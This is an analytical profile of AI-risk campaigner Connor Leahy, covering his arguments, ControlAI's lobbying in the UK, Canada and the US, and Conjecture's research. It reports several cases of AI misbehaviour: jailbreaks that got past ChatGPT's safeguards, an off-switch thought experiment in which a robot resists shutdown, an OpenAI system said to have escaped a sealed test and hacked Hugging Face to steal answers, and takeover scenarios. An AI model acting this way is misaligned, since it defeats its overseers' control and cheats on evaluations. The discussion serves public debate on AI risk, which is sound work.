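# Connor Leahy's influence on the AI-risk debate and the criticisms of his public style

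## Leahy's career and the case he makes about AI risk

Connor Leahy is a German-American AI researcher, entrepreneur and campaigner. He first became known for helping to build some of the earliest publicly downloadable large language models (programs that learn to write by predicting text), and later for warning that AI could wipe out humanity. Since 2026 he has led the US work of ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. His critics criticise his research record, his turn against the kind of open release he once practised, and the way he talks.

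### From EleutherAI to ControlAI

In 2019, while still a student, Leahy built a setup in his dormitory room to train a model similar to GPT-2, whose full version OpenAI was then withholding. In July 2020 he, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI, an online collective of volunteers who set out to reproduce OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, and release the result for free. EleutherAI's models were open, meaning that anyone could download and run the trained weights, the billions of numbers that determine what a model does. Leahy's later argument relies on the fact that a company can switch off a model it serves from its own computers, but nobody can recall weights that strangers have already copied.

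His next venture was Conjecture, a for-profit company in London that worked on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. According to *Conjecture*, a wiki entry from July 2022, Leahy founded it that year with Black and Gabriel Alfour, and most of the early staff came from EleutherAI. The investors included the brothers Patrick and John Collison, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried. Some accounts give March 2022 as the founding date, but according to another, four people were already on the team in late 2021. A small group was probably at work before the company formally started. The public announcement came on April 8, 2022.

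In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, which he had previously advised. Whether he also co-founded ControlAI is disputed. Longterm Wiki's *Connor Leahy at ControlAI* lists him as co-founder and adviser from November 2023, but that entry relies on a single source, which a language model checked. ControlAI's own pages don't support the claim. Its *About Us* page lists only Andrea Miotti as founder. The biography in its *Connor Leahy* page credits Leahy with founding EleutherAI and Conjecture, but calls him only the US executive director of ControlAI. A biography written to promote him would probably mention it if he had co-founded the organisation. It is safest to describe him as an early ally and adviser who later became a director.

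### Why he expects machines to take control

The main statement of his argument is *The Compendium*, an online text for readers with no technical background, which Leahy, Alfour, Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi published in October 2024. Much of the reasoning behind it is easier to follow in a 2023 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?*, in which the host, Spencer Greenberg, put the standard objections to him one at a time.

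Leahy and colleagues begin their argument in *The Compendium* with the claim that companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The term usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. *The Compendium* uses it inconsistently, in one sentence for AI that exceeds human intelligence and in another for AI that can do every task a person can do on a computer. The argument relies on the second definition, because AI research is work that people do on computers.

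*The Compendium*'s claim that companies are pursuing AGI is easy to support. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company's new model, Astra, could be powerful enough to qualify, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The same passage of *The Compendium* makes a more contestable claim, that existing methods need only more resources, and no new insight, to reach AGI. Its evidence is how quickly AI has overtaken people on one benchmark after another. *The Compendium* concedes that humanity has no formal theory of intelligence and uses this against sceptics who say AGI is impossible, but the lack of a theory also means that nobody can prove the trend will continue.

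Leahy's next claim is that nobody can explain how these systems work. Programmers write ordinary software line by line and can usually trace a fault to the line that caused it. To make a neural network, developers instead set up a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs come out right. Leahy says that they grow such systems, an image he used again in the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, a podcast about *The Compendium*. In the 2023 interview he said that "we have no idea how these systems work". When Greenberg suggested that this was a bit of an exaggeration, Leahy agreed and changed it to "basically no idea".

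Leahy's claim was an empirical one about what was understood in June 2023. He said he could not explain why GPT had given a particular answer, or find the thought responsible and patch it. He also held that no one could tell from the numbers alone how a large model would act in a new situation. He guessed that the best physicists might solve the problem in about ten years if they dropped string theory and turned to neural networks.

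Companies get their chatbots to behave most of the time. One of their main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the kinds of answer they liked more likely. Leahy thinks this changes little beyond the model's outward behavior. In February 2023, when Microsoft's new Bing chatbot was threatening users, he told *Time* magazine that developers were putting "a nice little mask on them with a smiley face". In his view, an unexpected prompt could knock the mask off and reveal something clearly not human.

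As evidence, Leahy cited the jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's training. He told Greenberg that ChatGPT could describe fairly well what its makers wanted from it, then disregard all of it once someone typed the right words. OpenAI's staff had tried very hard to stop it saying bad things, but Twitter users had got past their safeguards in about two hours. Leahy is not reassured by the prospect of a cleverer system that understands people better, because he wants to know whether it would care.

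These failures are real, but the idea of an alien thing behind the mask is an interpretation. The failures also fit a more ordinary explanation, that training covers common situations well and strange ones badly. Leahy's argument may not depend much on which explanation is right. He said a business might accept a chatbot that occasionally says something silly, but the same unreliability would be unacceptable in a powerful system that goes on the internet, writes code and manipulates people.

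The remaining steps are predictions. An AI that can do everything a person does at a computer can do AI research, and Leahy and colleagues expect that it would then quickly become superintelligent. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* says this could happen before 2030, and Leahy warned in the summer of 2026 that it might happen sooner than people expect (IBTimes UK, *AI Whistleblower Warns Superintelligence Could Overtake Human Control by 2027*, 2026). If Brockman is right about Astra, the prediction that this would happen quickly can now be tested. But he said only that Astra could qualify, and *The Compendium* uses a much stricter standard, which requires an AI to be able to do every task.

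Leahy argues that a superintelligence would take control even without malice. Humans rather than chimpanzees run the planet because intelligence lets people get what they want. Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will do better with more energy, knowledge and intelligence, and other intelligent beings will tend to be in its way. *The Compendium* compares this to the many species that humans have driven to extinction without hating them. The argument rests on general reasoning about goals and an analogy from natural history, and nobody can test it on a superintelligence in advance.

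Leahy has two arguments against relying on an off switch to stop a dangerous AI, one older and one newer. In the older one, someone tells a robot to fetch coffee as fast as possible, sees it about to smash through a wall, and reaches for the off button. The robot blocks the person's hand because it can't deliver the coffee if it is switched off. It needs only a goal to do this, not a will to live. The newer argument is that people will not press the button. He says companies whose share price depends on AI are building it into everything, and open models run on hobbyists' machines all over the world, so no single button could stop them all. Greenberg added that off switches at nine companies out of ten would not help if the tenth company's system were the dangerous one.

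By 2023, Leahy thought it was clear where the goals would come from. AutoGPT, a hobbyist program released that spring, ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop. It prompted the model for a plan, carried out the first step (a web search, say), fed back the result and prompted it for the next step. Its built-in example goal was to make as much money as possible. Leahy said he expected systems of this type to end the world, though not AutoGPT itself, which was still too incoherent to be dangerous.

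Leahy dislikes giving more detail than that, because critics find one weak point in a scenario and then dismiss all scenarios like it. When Greenberg insisted, Leahy asked him to imagine a thousand copies of a system as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, without sleep or mercy, all told to maximise money. They might trade shares, but they might also find that blackmail and theft pay better. Greenberg pointed out that this was still some way from the end of the world, and Leahy described two ways it could lead there. Either the systems improve their own software and quickly overwhelm everyone, or they take over human work so quickly that people lose control of the economy. He thought the thousand copies might well be enough even without further improvement.

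By August 2026, Leahy could cite an incident in support of his argument. *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming* (Ashby, 2026) summarises an interview in which he described an OpenAI system that was struggling with a test inside a sealed environment. He said it found previously unknown software flaws, broke out, and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers. This is much better evidence for the claim about goals than the coffee robot, since the system broke into a company in pursuit of a test score. It is weaker evidence for the last step, the prediction that one day nobody will be able to investigate what such a system has done, because OpenAI still could.

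Some early readers of *The Compendium* rejected the premise that the stronger party always ends up in charge. One wrote that generals command forces no civilian agency could defeat, yet most countries do not have constant coups. The same reader noted that a small driver controls a very large truck, and asked why a powerful AI should not have a driver's seat too. The reader added that present models do not pursue a single objective regardless of everything else, and that they understand the nuances of an instruction quite well. Another reader observed that a coup takes coordination, even for a billion copies of a model. The reply was that copies of one model share nearly the same values, unlike soldiers, and can all receive the same update at once.

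The truck is the weaker comparison, since a truck has no plans of its own. The generals are a real difficulty for Leahy. But generals hold back largely because they expect subordinates to refuse the order and report it. Whether copies of an AI would refuse and report one another depends on what training has put into them, which is again the question of the mask.

None of this yields a probability that AI will kill everyone, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to work one out. The figures that insiders quote are best guesses, often about different things, since some cover only extinction and others include outcomes short of it. The early steps of Leahy's argument are observations, some stronger than others, and the later steps are forecasts, so a reader can accept everything he says about 2023 chatbots and still doubt his conclusion.

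### From a pause to a prohibition

In March 2023 Leahy signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks. The letter called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but contained no policy proposal. By that autumn, when the UK held its first AI Safety Summit, he was working with ControlAI to persuade governments to impose a pause on AGI development.

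A year later, *The Compendium* called for opposition to the whole race and for global institutions mature enough to develop the technology responsibly, which leaves room for building it eventually. Leahy now makes a stricter demand, that superintelligence be illegal everywhere. He compares it to nuclear weapons, but regards it as an "adversary" rather than a weapon. In Ashby's summary of his view, a superintelligence would destroy the country that built it, so it makes no difference who gets there first. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, makes the same demand on ControlAI's behalf and urges governments not to wait for another warning shot. On its page about its US work, ControlAI declines to support moratoriums on AI data centres because they do not address the extinction risk.

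A prohibition of superintelligence is in one respect less demanding than the 2023 letter, which would have stopped the leading laboratories at once and then lapsed. The prohibition is meant to bind every country, but it leaves alone any system below the threshold for superintelligence, so its effect depends heavily on where that threshold is set. ControlAI sets it very high, defining superintelligence as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, sets it much lower. It covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. AGI in the ordinary sense would meet the first test, and going by Brockman's description, a model that OpenAI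 has already released might meet it too. The bill would separately pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator has rules in place.

The change in what Leahy asks for fits a change in how much time he thinks is left. A pause makes sense if researchers can use it to solve alignment. In 2023 he could imagine physicists figuring out the inner workings of neural networks within a decade. The 2024 text says the work would take breakthroughs worthy of Nobel prizes and perhaps trillions of dollars, and suggests that there is too little time for it. If that is right, a halt with an end date only postpones the problem. His 2026 post *You can only build safe ASI if ASI is globally banned* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) argues that people who would rather build a safe version than forbid the dangerous one need the ban first. Taken literally, the title leaves open that somebody could eventually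 build a safe one under the ban.

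## His influence on campaigns to pause or ban advanced AI

### The 2023 letters and the Bletchley summit

Leahy signed both open letters of 2023, but this is weak evidence of influence because many better-known people signed them too. In January 2026 Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative, quoted both letters in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. According to Hansard (2026), the official record, he did not name Leahy among the signatories but did name Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google to warn about AI.

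On 10 October 2023, before the UK government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, Leahy's company Conjecture and the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, held a public briefing at London's Conway Hall on what the summit should achieve. Leahy and Sir Robert Buckland, a Conservative MP, gave speeches. The organisers' announcement, *AI Summit Talks Navigating Existential Risk*, lists Andrea Miotti as a panellist and as Conjecture's head of strategy and governance. Miotti, who now runs ControlAI, was therefore working for Conjecture in the same autumn that ControlAI was campaigning for a pause.

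The summit produced a declaration from 28 countries but no pause, and the UK launched an AI Safety Institute to test new models. Accounts of Leahy's career also mention a talk at the House of Lords that year and an invitation to the summit. Those would show that he had access to politicians, but not that he changed a minister's mind.

Leahy has no known formal role in PauseAI, a protest group that campaigns to halt training of the most powerful models. His visible ties to it are looser. He opened an evening on existential risk at an Amsterdam debating centre, and Pakhuis de Zwijger's *AI existential risk and what to do about it* listed a panel that included "one of the first AI Safety activists", whom it did not name. In April 2026 Alon Torres used material from both ControlAI and PauseAI in a kit for people who brief members of Congress. The two groups evidently share some resources and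 probably some supporters, but this does not show that Leahy shaped PauseAI.

### How ControlAI recruited UK parliamentarians

ControlAI's UK campaign began at the end of 2024. ControlAI says on its UK page that it started briefing lawmakers systematically in November. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, which Miotti posted as Andrea (2026), counts results from December. An assessment of the campaign that lgonza and a co-author published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 also uses December as the starting date. ControlAI probably held a few meetings in November and began counting a month later.

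Policy advisers write to parliamentarians, usually with no introduction, and ask for a meeting. At the meeting they explain the extinction risk and ask the parliamentarian to support a short public statement. About three people did this full time. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, one of them, García Martínez, describes briefing more than 70 parliamentarians by mid-May 2025, mostly with a colleague. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the Lords, and the rest came from the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

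The number of supporters passed 100 in December 2025 (The Epoch Times, *More than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*) and had reached 125 by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. At the end of July, Ahmed (2026) still gave the figure as more than 125 in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, so either recruitment had slowed or the figure was out of date.

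The statement they signed is milder than anything Leahy now asks for. In it, they note that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority, and add that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They then ask the UK government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems, without mentioning a pause or a ban. Labour made that promise in its manifesto before winning power in July 2024, so a Labour MP who signed would only be asking the government to keep its word.

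Some supporters of ControlAI's campaign plainly want a ban, but a signature alone doesn't show that someone does. Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, for example, is listed as a supporter on its *Campaign Statement* page. When he spoke in the Lords in January 2026, he asked for an agreed definition of AGI, better-coordinated global standards and more work on alignment.

### Two debates and an amendment

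The Lords held two short debates that month, in a format that ends with a minister's reply and no vote. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened the debate on 8 January and thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, opened the debate on 29 January by asking what plans the government had for an international moratorium on superintelligence. He also thanked ControlAI (Hansard, 2026).

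Hunt did not persuade the whole House, and the ten peers who spoke before the minister split about evenly. The Bishop of Hereford called a moratorium the only safe way forward. Lord Tarassenko, after talking to colleagues at two of the UK's national AI institutes, thought it would be unenforceable. Baroness Neville-Jones found it highly desirable but impossible in the short term while Donald Trump was president. Lord Markham, who made the most developed objection, said North Korea got nuclear weapons even though they require enriched uranium and huge plants that other countries can see. Superintelligence would be easier to hide, he said, so a one-sided moratorium could hand it to the worst actors. Leahy wants a worldwide halt, but Markham's objection still raises the question of how anyone would police one.

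The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use. She would not speculate about legislation.

A cross-party group of MPs made the first attempt to change the law on 18 March 2026, when they tabled an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the group's input, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one that threatened critical infrastructure or human life on a large scale. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it could, if passed, become the first law to define superintelligence.

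lgonza and the co-author describe the tabling as the first time Parliament had considered binding powers framed around catastrophic AI risk. They also say that the House had not yet considered the amendment, which is the more accurate description. In September 2026, speakers at an event in Parliament were still asking for AI safeguards in the cyber security bill, as Figueiredo (2026), in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*, reported.

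### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

Sobel's next attempt was far more ambitious. ControlAI published a complete draft law on 7 September 2026, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped write it, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Sobel introduced it in the Commons on 8 September as a private member's bill, a bill from a legislator who is not a minister.

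ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage UK security because it can neutralise, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who developed one intentionally, or with reckless disregard for the risk, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The court would have to order the model's weights destroyed, except where it needed them as evidence.

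The bill also applies to systems well below that threshold. It lists four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Work designed to make an AI materially better at doing any of these independently would count as helping to develop superintelligence. Automated AI research would be an offence in itself, with the same maximum penalties.

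That makes the draft much stricter than a ban on superintelligence alone. Leahy told Canadian MPs in December 2025 that companies were already racing to automate AI research, so the bill would criminalise work the industry is doing now as well as the development of superintelligence, which nobody has yet built. Good intentions would be no defence to a charge of intentional development. A London company that trained a model to break into its customers' networks could face prosecution, even if its purpose was to help them fix security flaws.

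The government declined to support the bill on the day Sobel presented it. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government did not consider a ban the "right approach", but that ministers were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. Private members' bills very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The September reports gave no date for a second reading, the stage at which MPs first debate a bill's principles. By then, nearly two years of briefings had produced signatures, debates and two legislative proposals, but no change in UK law.

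### Was the recruitment unusually fast?

lgonza and the co-author think it was among the fastest in recent British political history. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also had a chance to comment on their draft, and supplied much of the data. The authors declare all this openly as a potential conflict of interest, and they invite criticism.

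They compared ControlAI with eight other UK campaigns, chosen for variety in method, size and political setting. For each campaign, they recorded how many people it recruited, how long that took, its staff and its initial advantages. The comparison is difficult because the campaigns counted very different things. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, while the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected them from local councillors. The Conservative Environment Network built a caucus over 15 years.

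Two other campaigns are similar enough to ControlAI's for a useful comparison. ControlAI gathered 125 names in 16 months, or nearly eight a month. Zero Hour, which asks parliamentarians to back a climate and nature bill, recruited 246 in about five and a half years, or fewer than four a month. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, recruited 87 MPs in a year, or about seven a month. ControlAI recruited MPs more slowly, with about 47 in its 16 months, or three a month.

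The paper's answer to this is fair. The People's Pledge had a sympathetic press, 61 per cent public support in a YouGov poll before it launched, and Boris Johnson's signature within ten days. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament and was campaigning on a subject that many politicians had never thought about. For three people starting from there, 125 signatures is a good result. But the paper also rates the commitment ControlAI asked for as "high", which is generous for a statement asking the government to do what it had already promised.

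About 48.5 per cent of politicians who were not already supporters reportedly signed after a meeting. Politicians who agree to meet an AI safety group are probably more receptive than those who ignore its email, so the figure is a poor guide to Parliament as a whole. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce roughly 80 signatures. The other 45 or so signatories must have signed by email or before their meeting, which suggests that many needed little persuasion.

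Signatures are also ControlAI's strongest measure. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign collected 412 MPs' signatures on a parliamentary motion, a lighter commitment, but it won the Climate Change Act within three and a half years. ControlAI has won no comparable law, and one reason may be its limited access to ministers. By the paper's own count, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with industry or its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI has concentrated on backbenchers, who can ask questions and table amendments but do not write government bills.

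### The campaigns in North America

Leahy now leads ControlAI's US work, which the organization credits with over 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025. Most of these probably took place before he took charge, because Andrea Miotti was already reporting briefings at more than 90 congressional offices in March 2026, the month Leahy announced he was joining. Little more than one full-time employee had done that work. Leahy may have helped as an adviser, but the number does not measure what he has achieved as director.

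Leahy's own contribution in Canada has been testimony to a House of Commons committee, where he appeared with Gabriel Alfour on 1 December 2025. He asked Canada to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction risk, begin negotiating an international ban, and prevent its development on Canadian soil. In the House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2025), Alfour says he helped found ControlAI, while Leahy calls himself only an adviser, which is further reason to doubt the claim that Leahy co-founded it.

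He testified again in April 2026, this time to a Senate committee, and got a mixed reception. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor on the same panel, called the threats he described sobering and said there should be "no-go zones" for AI. Senator Paula Simons said she did not believe in the Butlerian Jihad, the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and put her questions to Laidlaw rather than Leahy, according to the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026).

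Miotti says that ControlAI's work led to a series of Canadian hearings, where Leahy was one of at least seven witnesses. Samuel Buteau, a former colleague of the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, runs the Canadian campaign. ControlAI says it briefed more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators in just over nine months.

In June 2026, ControlAI launched a public campaign in Canada with the support of more than 30 MPs and senators, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. The Canadian supporters signed a statement much closer to Leahy's position than the one the British supporters signed. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada explicitly calls for an international regime to prohibit superintelligence, and one MP signed it on behalf of the Bloc Québécois's MPs.

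There is no good evidence that ControlAI had a part in the bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar unveiled in Washington on 23 September 2026. Their summary does not mention the group. When they announced their plan earlier that month, they cited recent hackings by "rogue" AI models, according to Slashdot's *Bernie Sanders Proposes Artificial Superintelligence Ban Amid Rogue AI Hackings* (2026). ControlAI did say it was working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, so some contact is possible. Miotti also published his call for a prohibition in *Time* on the day of the unveiling, but he could have timed it by following the news, without any help from Sanders.

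### Who deserves the credit

The strongest argument for Leahy's influence is that he helped supply ControlAI with its people and arguments. Miotti worked for him at Conjecture, Alfour co-founded Conjecture with him and then helped found ControlAI, and all three helped write *The Compendium*. When legislators began arguing for a prohibition, some used terms very similar to his.

Five weeks after Leahy gave his three recommendations in Ottawa, Fairfax put the same three to the UK government. Leahy had told the Canadians that the Cold War superpowers managed to sign "a landmark nuclear de-escalation treaty", and on 29 January Hunt used the same phrase to make the same point. Like Leahy before them, Goldsmith and the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones quoted the admission by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of how AI systems work. Baroness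 Foster, who also thanked ControlAI, spoke, as Leahy does, of growing AI systems.

Fairfax and Hunt had ControlAI's help, so they and Leahy most likely drew on the same briefing notes. Leahy may have written some of the notes, or ControlAI's staff may have written parts of both his testimony and the peers' speeches. Either way, the arguments reached Parliament from the group around him, which counts as influence, though not his alone.

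One argument against giving Leahy much credit is that no speaker in either debate mentioned him. The peers relied on Hinton, Bengio, Amodei, Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, and the head of MI5, whose warning about AI systems escaping human control was the basis of Fairfax's question. Foster also cited a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be developed safely. Hinton, Bengio and over 800 other prominent people had signed it, according to a commentary from RUSI, a defence think tank. On 3 February Tarassenko pressed the government again, prompted by a new international safety report that Bengio had chaired (Hansard, 2026).

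Some of the politicians had also become concerned about AI on their own. Fairfax said he first spoke about AI in the Lords in his twenties, after reading a book by an Oxford astrophysicist. Clement-Jones had co-chaired a parliamentary group on AI for nine years. In the US, Representative Ted Lieu signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk well before ControlAI began briefing anyone in Congress.

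Lieu's later bill is also the clearest example of events driving legislation. Days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, Lieu and a Republican colleague proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of dangerous models, according to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack, IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported. Sobel also wrote of an "early warning shot" in an article backing ControlAI's call for binding regulation.

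The incidents can explain only part of the campaigns' progress. ControlAI had its first 100 British signatures seven months before the Hugging Face attack, and the Lords debates and Sobel's first amendment also came earlier. The attack is a much better explanation for Congress's interest in the summer and the attention two proposed bans received in September. By the time of the attack, ControlAI already had a sympathetic MP in the UK and could provide a finished bill. Miotti and a handful of advisers had done most of that preparation, and Leahy was still running Conjecture for all but the last few months of that work.

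## Conjecture's research record and his change of mind on open models

Leahy speaks to politicians as someone who has built language models and run a company that tried to make them safe. That standing is weaker if, as critics charge, the company's research was poor and he made his name with the kind of open release he now warns against. Anonymous critics using the name Omega made both charges most fully in a June 2023 post about Conjecture on the Effective Altruism Forum.

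The critics said they had experience in alignment research, and Conjecture's reply refers to two of them. They had already published a similar critique of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit in California. They said more than 90 per cent of the piece on Conjecture came from public information and their own impressions, formed partly in conversation with people in the field, and the rest came from sources they would not name.

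Readers can check most of the charges about research and open models for themselves, but outsiders can't settle the charge that Leahy told funders whatever they wanted to hear, so the anonymity matters more for that one. One safety researcher recalled him saying that he would tell investors Conjecture was very interested in products, when its main concern was safety. A commenter who had talked to current and former staff had heard instead that Leahy was very direct with investors about the risks of AI.

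Conjecture's leadership called the critique a "hit piece" and declined to answer it line by line. They alleged that most of it came from confidential discussions in August 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business. The critics denied this. The leadership did agree that Conjecture's research output had been weak, and pointed out that the company had already said so in public.

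Conjecture's leadership thought the real disagreement was about strategy, and blamed parts of the safety community for supporting the companies that were building superintelligence. They wrote that anyone who wanted to slow the race should push for a ban on developing superintelligence. So Conjecture was already arguing for a ban in June 2023, when Leahy was still publicly campaigning mostly for a pause.

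### The research of 2022

Conjecture's best-known early publication was a long post on "simulators" by two people who shared the pseudonym janus. They argued that a model trained only to predict text is more like the laws of physics than like a person, because it carries forward whatever situation the prompt sets up. The characters in the text, which they called simulacra, may have goals even if the model that produces them has none. On this view, a jailbreak works by bringing out a different character.

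The "polytope lens", by Sid Black, Lee Sharkey and colleagues, was more mathematical. In many neural networks, each neuron either passes on its input or outputs zero. For any fixed set of active neurons, the whole network reduces to a linear function, y = Wx + b. The possible on-off patterns therefore divide the space of inputs into a huge number of flat-sided regions, or polytopes, each with its own W and b. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand networks one neuron at a time, as researchers had hoped to do. The post proposed the regions as a better unit of analysis.

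Sharkey and two colleagues approached the same problem differently in December 2022, with sparse autoencoders. They started from the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so that each concept is spread over many neurons and the concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller program that tries to pull them apart. It takes the network's internal activity x, converts it into a much longer list of numbers h, and then tries to rebuild x from h. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the size of h:

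‖x − Dh‖² + λ Σ|hᵢ|

The penalty forces most entries in h to zero, so the program has to represent each piece of activity with only a few. Ideally, each entry then corresponds to one concept. Sharkey's team showed that this worked on artificial data in which they had planted the concepts.

The critics judged that all of Conjecture's early research combined would fall short of the standard for a workshop paper, which needs less novelty than a full conference paper. By then Conjecture had raised about $10 million and had at least 22 staff. The critics found the simulators post helpful for newcomers but not very new to specialists. They also complained that it presented speculation with too much confidence, such as the suggestion that a model playing a superintelligent AI would simply be superintelligent. Conjecture had already conceded part of this in a review of its first months, writing that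 it had invested too much in the post and that experienced researchers hadn't found the framing useful.

A commenter on the critique replied that Conjecture was doing hits-based research, trying many risky ideas in the expectation that most would fail and a few would matter greatly. After the polytope project, the team had started a new short project roughly every two weeks, written up its findings and moved on if they were not promising enough. The commenter argued that judging such a group by its early output would push everyone towards safe, incremental work.

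Another commenter asked how funders should then decide whom to back. Anybody can claim to be pursuing hits, so funders need some reason to expect one. The first commenter answered that they should judge the process that generates the ideas, and gave the Alignment Research Center as an example of a group worth backing before it had results. The critics pointed out that its theory team had three people and was led by Paul Christiano, who had done important work before founding it. They knew of nothing comparable by Conjecture's leaders. When the commenter said that three people had done some of Conjecture's better work in two weeks, the critics replied that the cost of the failures had to count too.

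I think the critics made the stronger case on funding policy, but the exchange didn't settle whether Conjecture's research had already produced a major success.

### What became of the ideas

The critique barely discussed Conjecture's work on sparse autoencoders, concentrating on the posts that Conjecture's leaders had been most excited about in the autumn of 2022. In June 2023, the month the critique appeared, two independent researchers, Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs, published a replication of Conjecture's result on artificial data. By September they and three others, including Sharkey, had applied the method to real language models and found that many of the features it identified corresponded to recognisable concepts. Their paper was accepted by a leading machine-learning conference, whose standard is much higher than the one the critics had used.

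Anthropic followed with its own results in October 2023 and extracted millions of concepts from one of its commercial models in May 2024. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-4 the next month, in work led by Leo Gao, Leahy's co-founder at EleutherAI. Conjecture can't take all the credit, because neuroscientists had used similar mathematics since the 1990s and Anthropic's researchers had suggested the approach in a paper on overlapping concepts before Sharkey's team posted its results. But the first conference paper built directly on Conjecture's post.

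Sparse autoencoders have since come to seem less promising. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that the autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and made them a lower priority. That same month Anthropic used a related technique to trace some of the steps a model took to reach its answers. The method has helped researchers find out what a model might be representing, but has been disappointing as a dependable safety tool.

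The simulators post has also lasted better than the critics expected. Murray Shanahan and two colleagues used its vocabulary in *Nature* in November 2023 to argue that people should think of a chatbot as playing a role. In 2025 researchers found that a model trained to write insecure computer code could start giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. OpenAI's researchers used a sparse autoencoder to examine such a model and found that the strongest influence on this behaviour was a feature they called a "toxic persona". This is roughly what one would expect from janus's account, and the experiment combined two of Conjecture's early ideas. In February 2026 Anthropic researchers similarly described their own assistant as a character that training selects and refines.

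The framing is limited because Janus was writing about models that only predict text. Companies now also train models heavily to succeed at tasks, and a system trained this way may be more than an actor following a script. The polytope lens has had a much smaller following.

So the critics described the state of the posts fairly but underestimated their content. This helps Conjecture's reputation more than Leahy's, because other people wrote the work that lasted, and most of them had left by the time it proved valuable. The two people behind janus left in late 2022. Sharkey and several other interpretability researchers left after Conjecture changed direction. Leahy had reasons for the change. In a talk at MIT in March 2023, he argued that this kind of interpretability faced serious barriers and would probably be dangerous on balance. Still, a hits-based strategy depends on recognising hits,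 and Conjecture turned away from its best one a few months before the rest of the field took it up.

Conjecture also helped the field outside its own research by acting as the legal and financial home in London for MATS and ARENA, two programmes that train new safety researchers. Its own incubator for independent researchers, Refine, closed after failing to meet its aims.

### Cognitive emulation

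In February 2023, Conjecture announced its new direction, cognitive emulation. It wanted to build systems whose limits were known in advance, instead of trying to give a powerful AI the right goals. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes a system made of many small parts, each handling one kind of task in steps that a person can read and correct. The system would use language models sparingly and no autonomous agents. If this worked, developers would know what a system could do before they released it, and the main remaining danger would be people misusing it.

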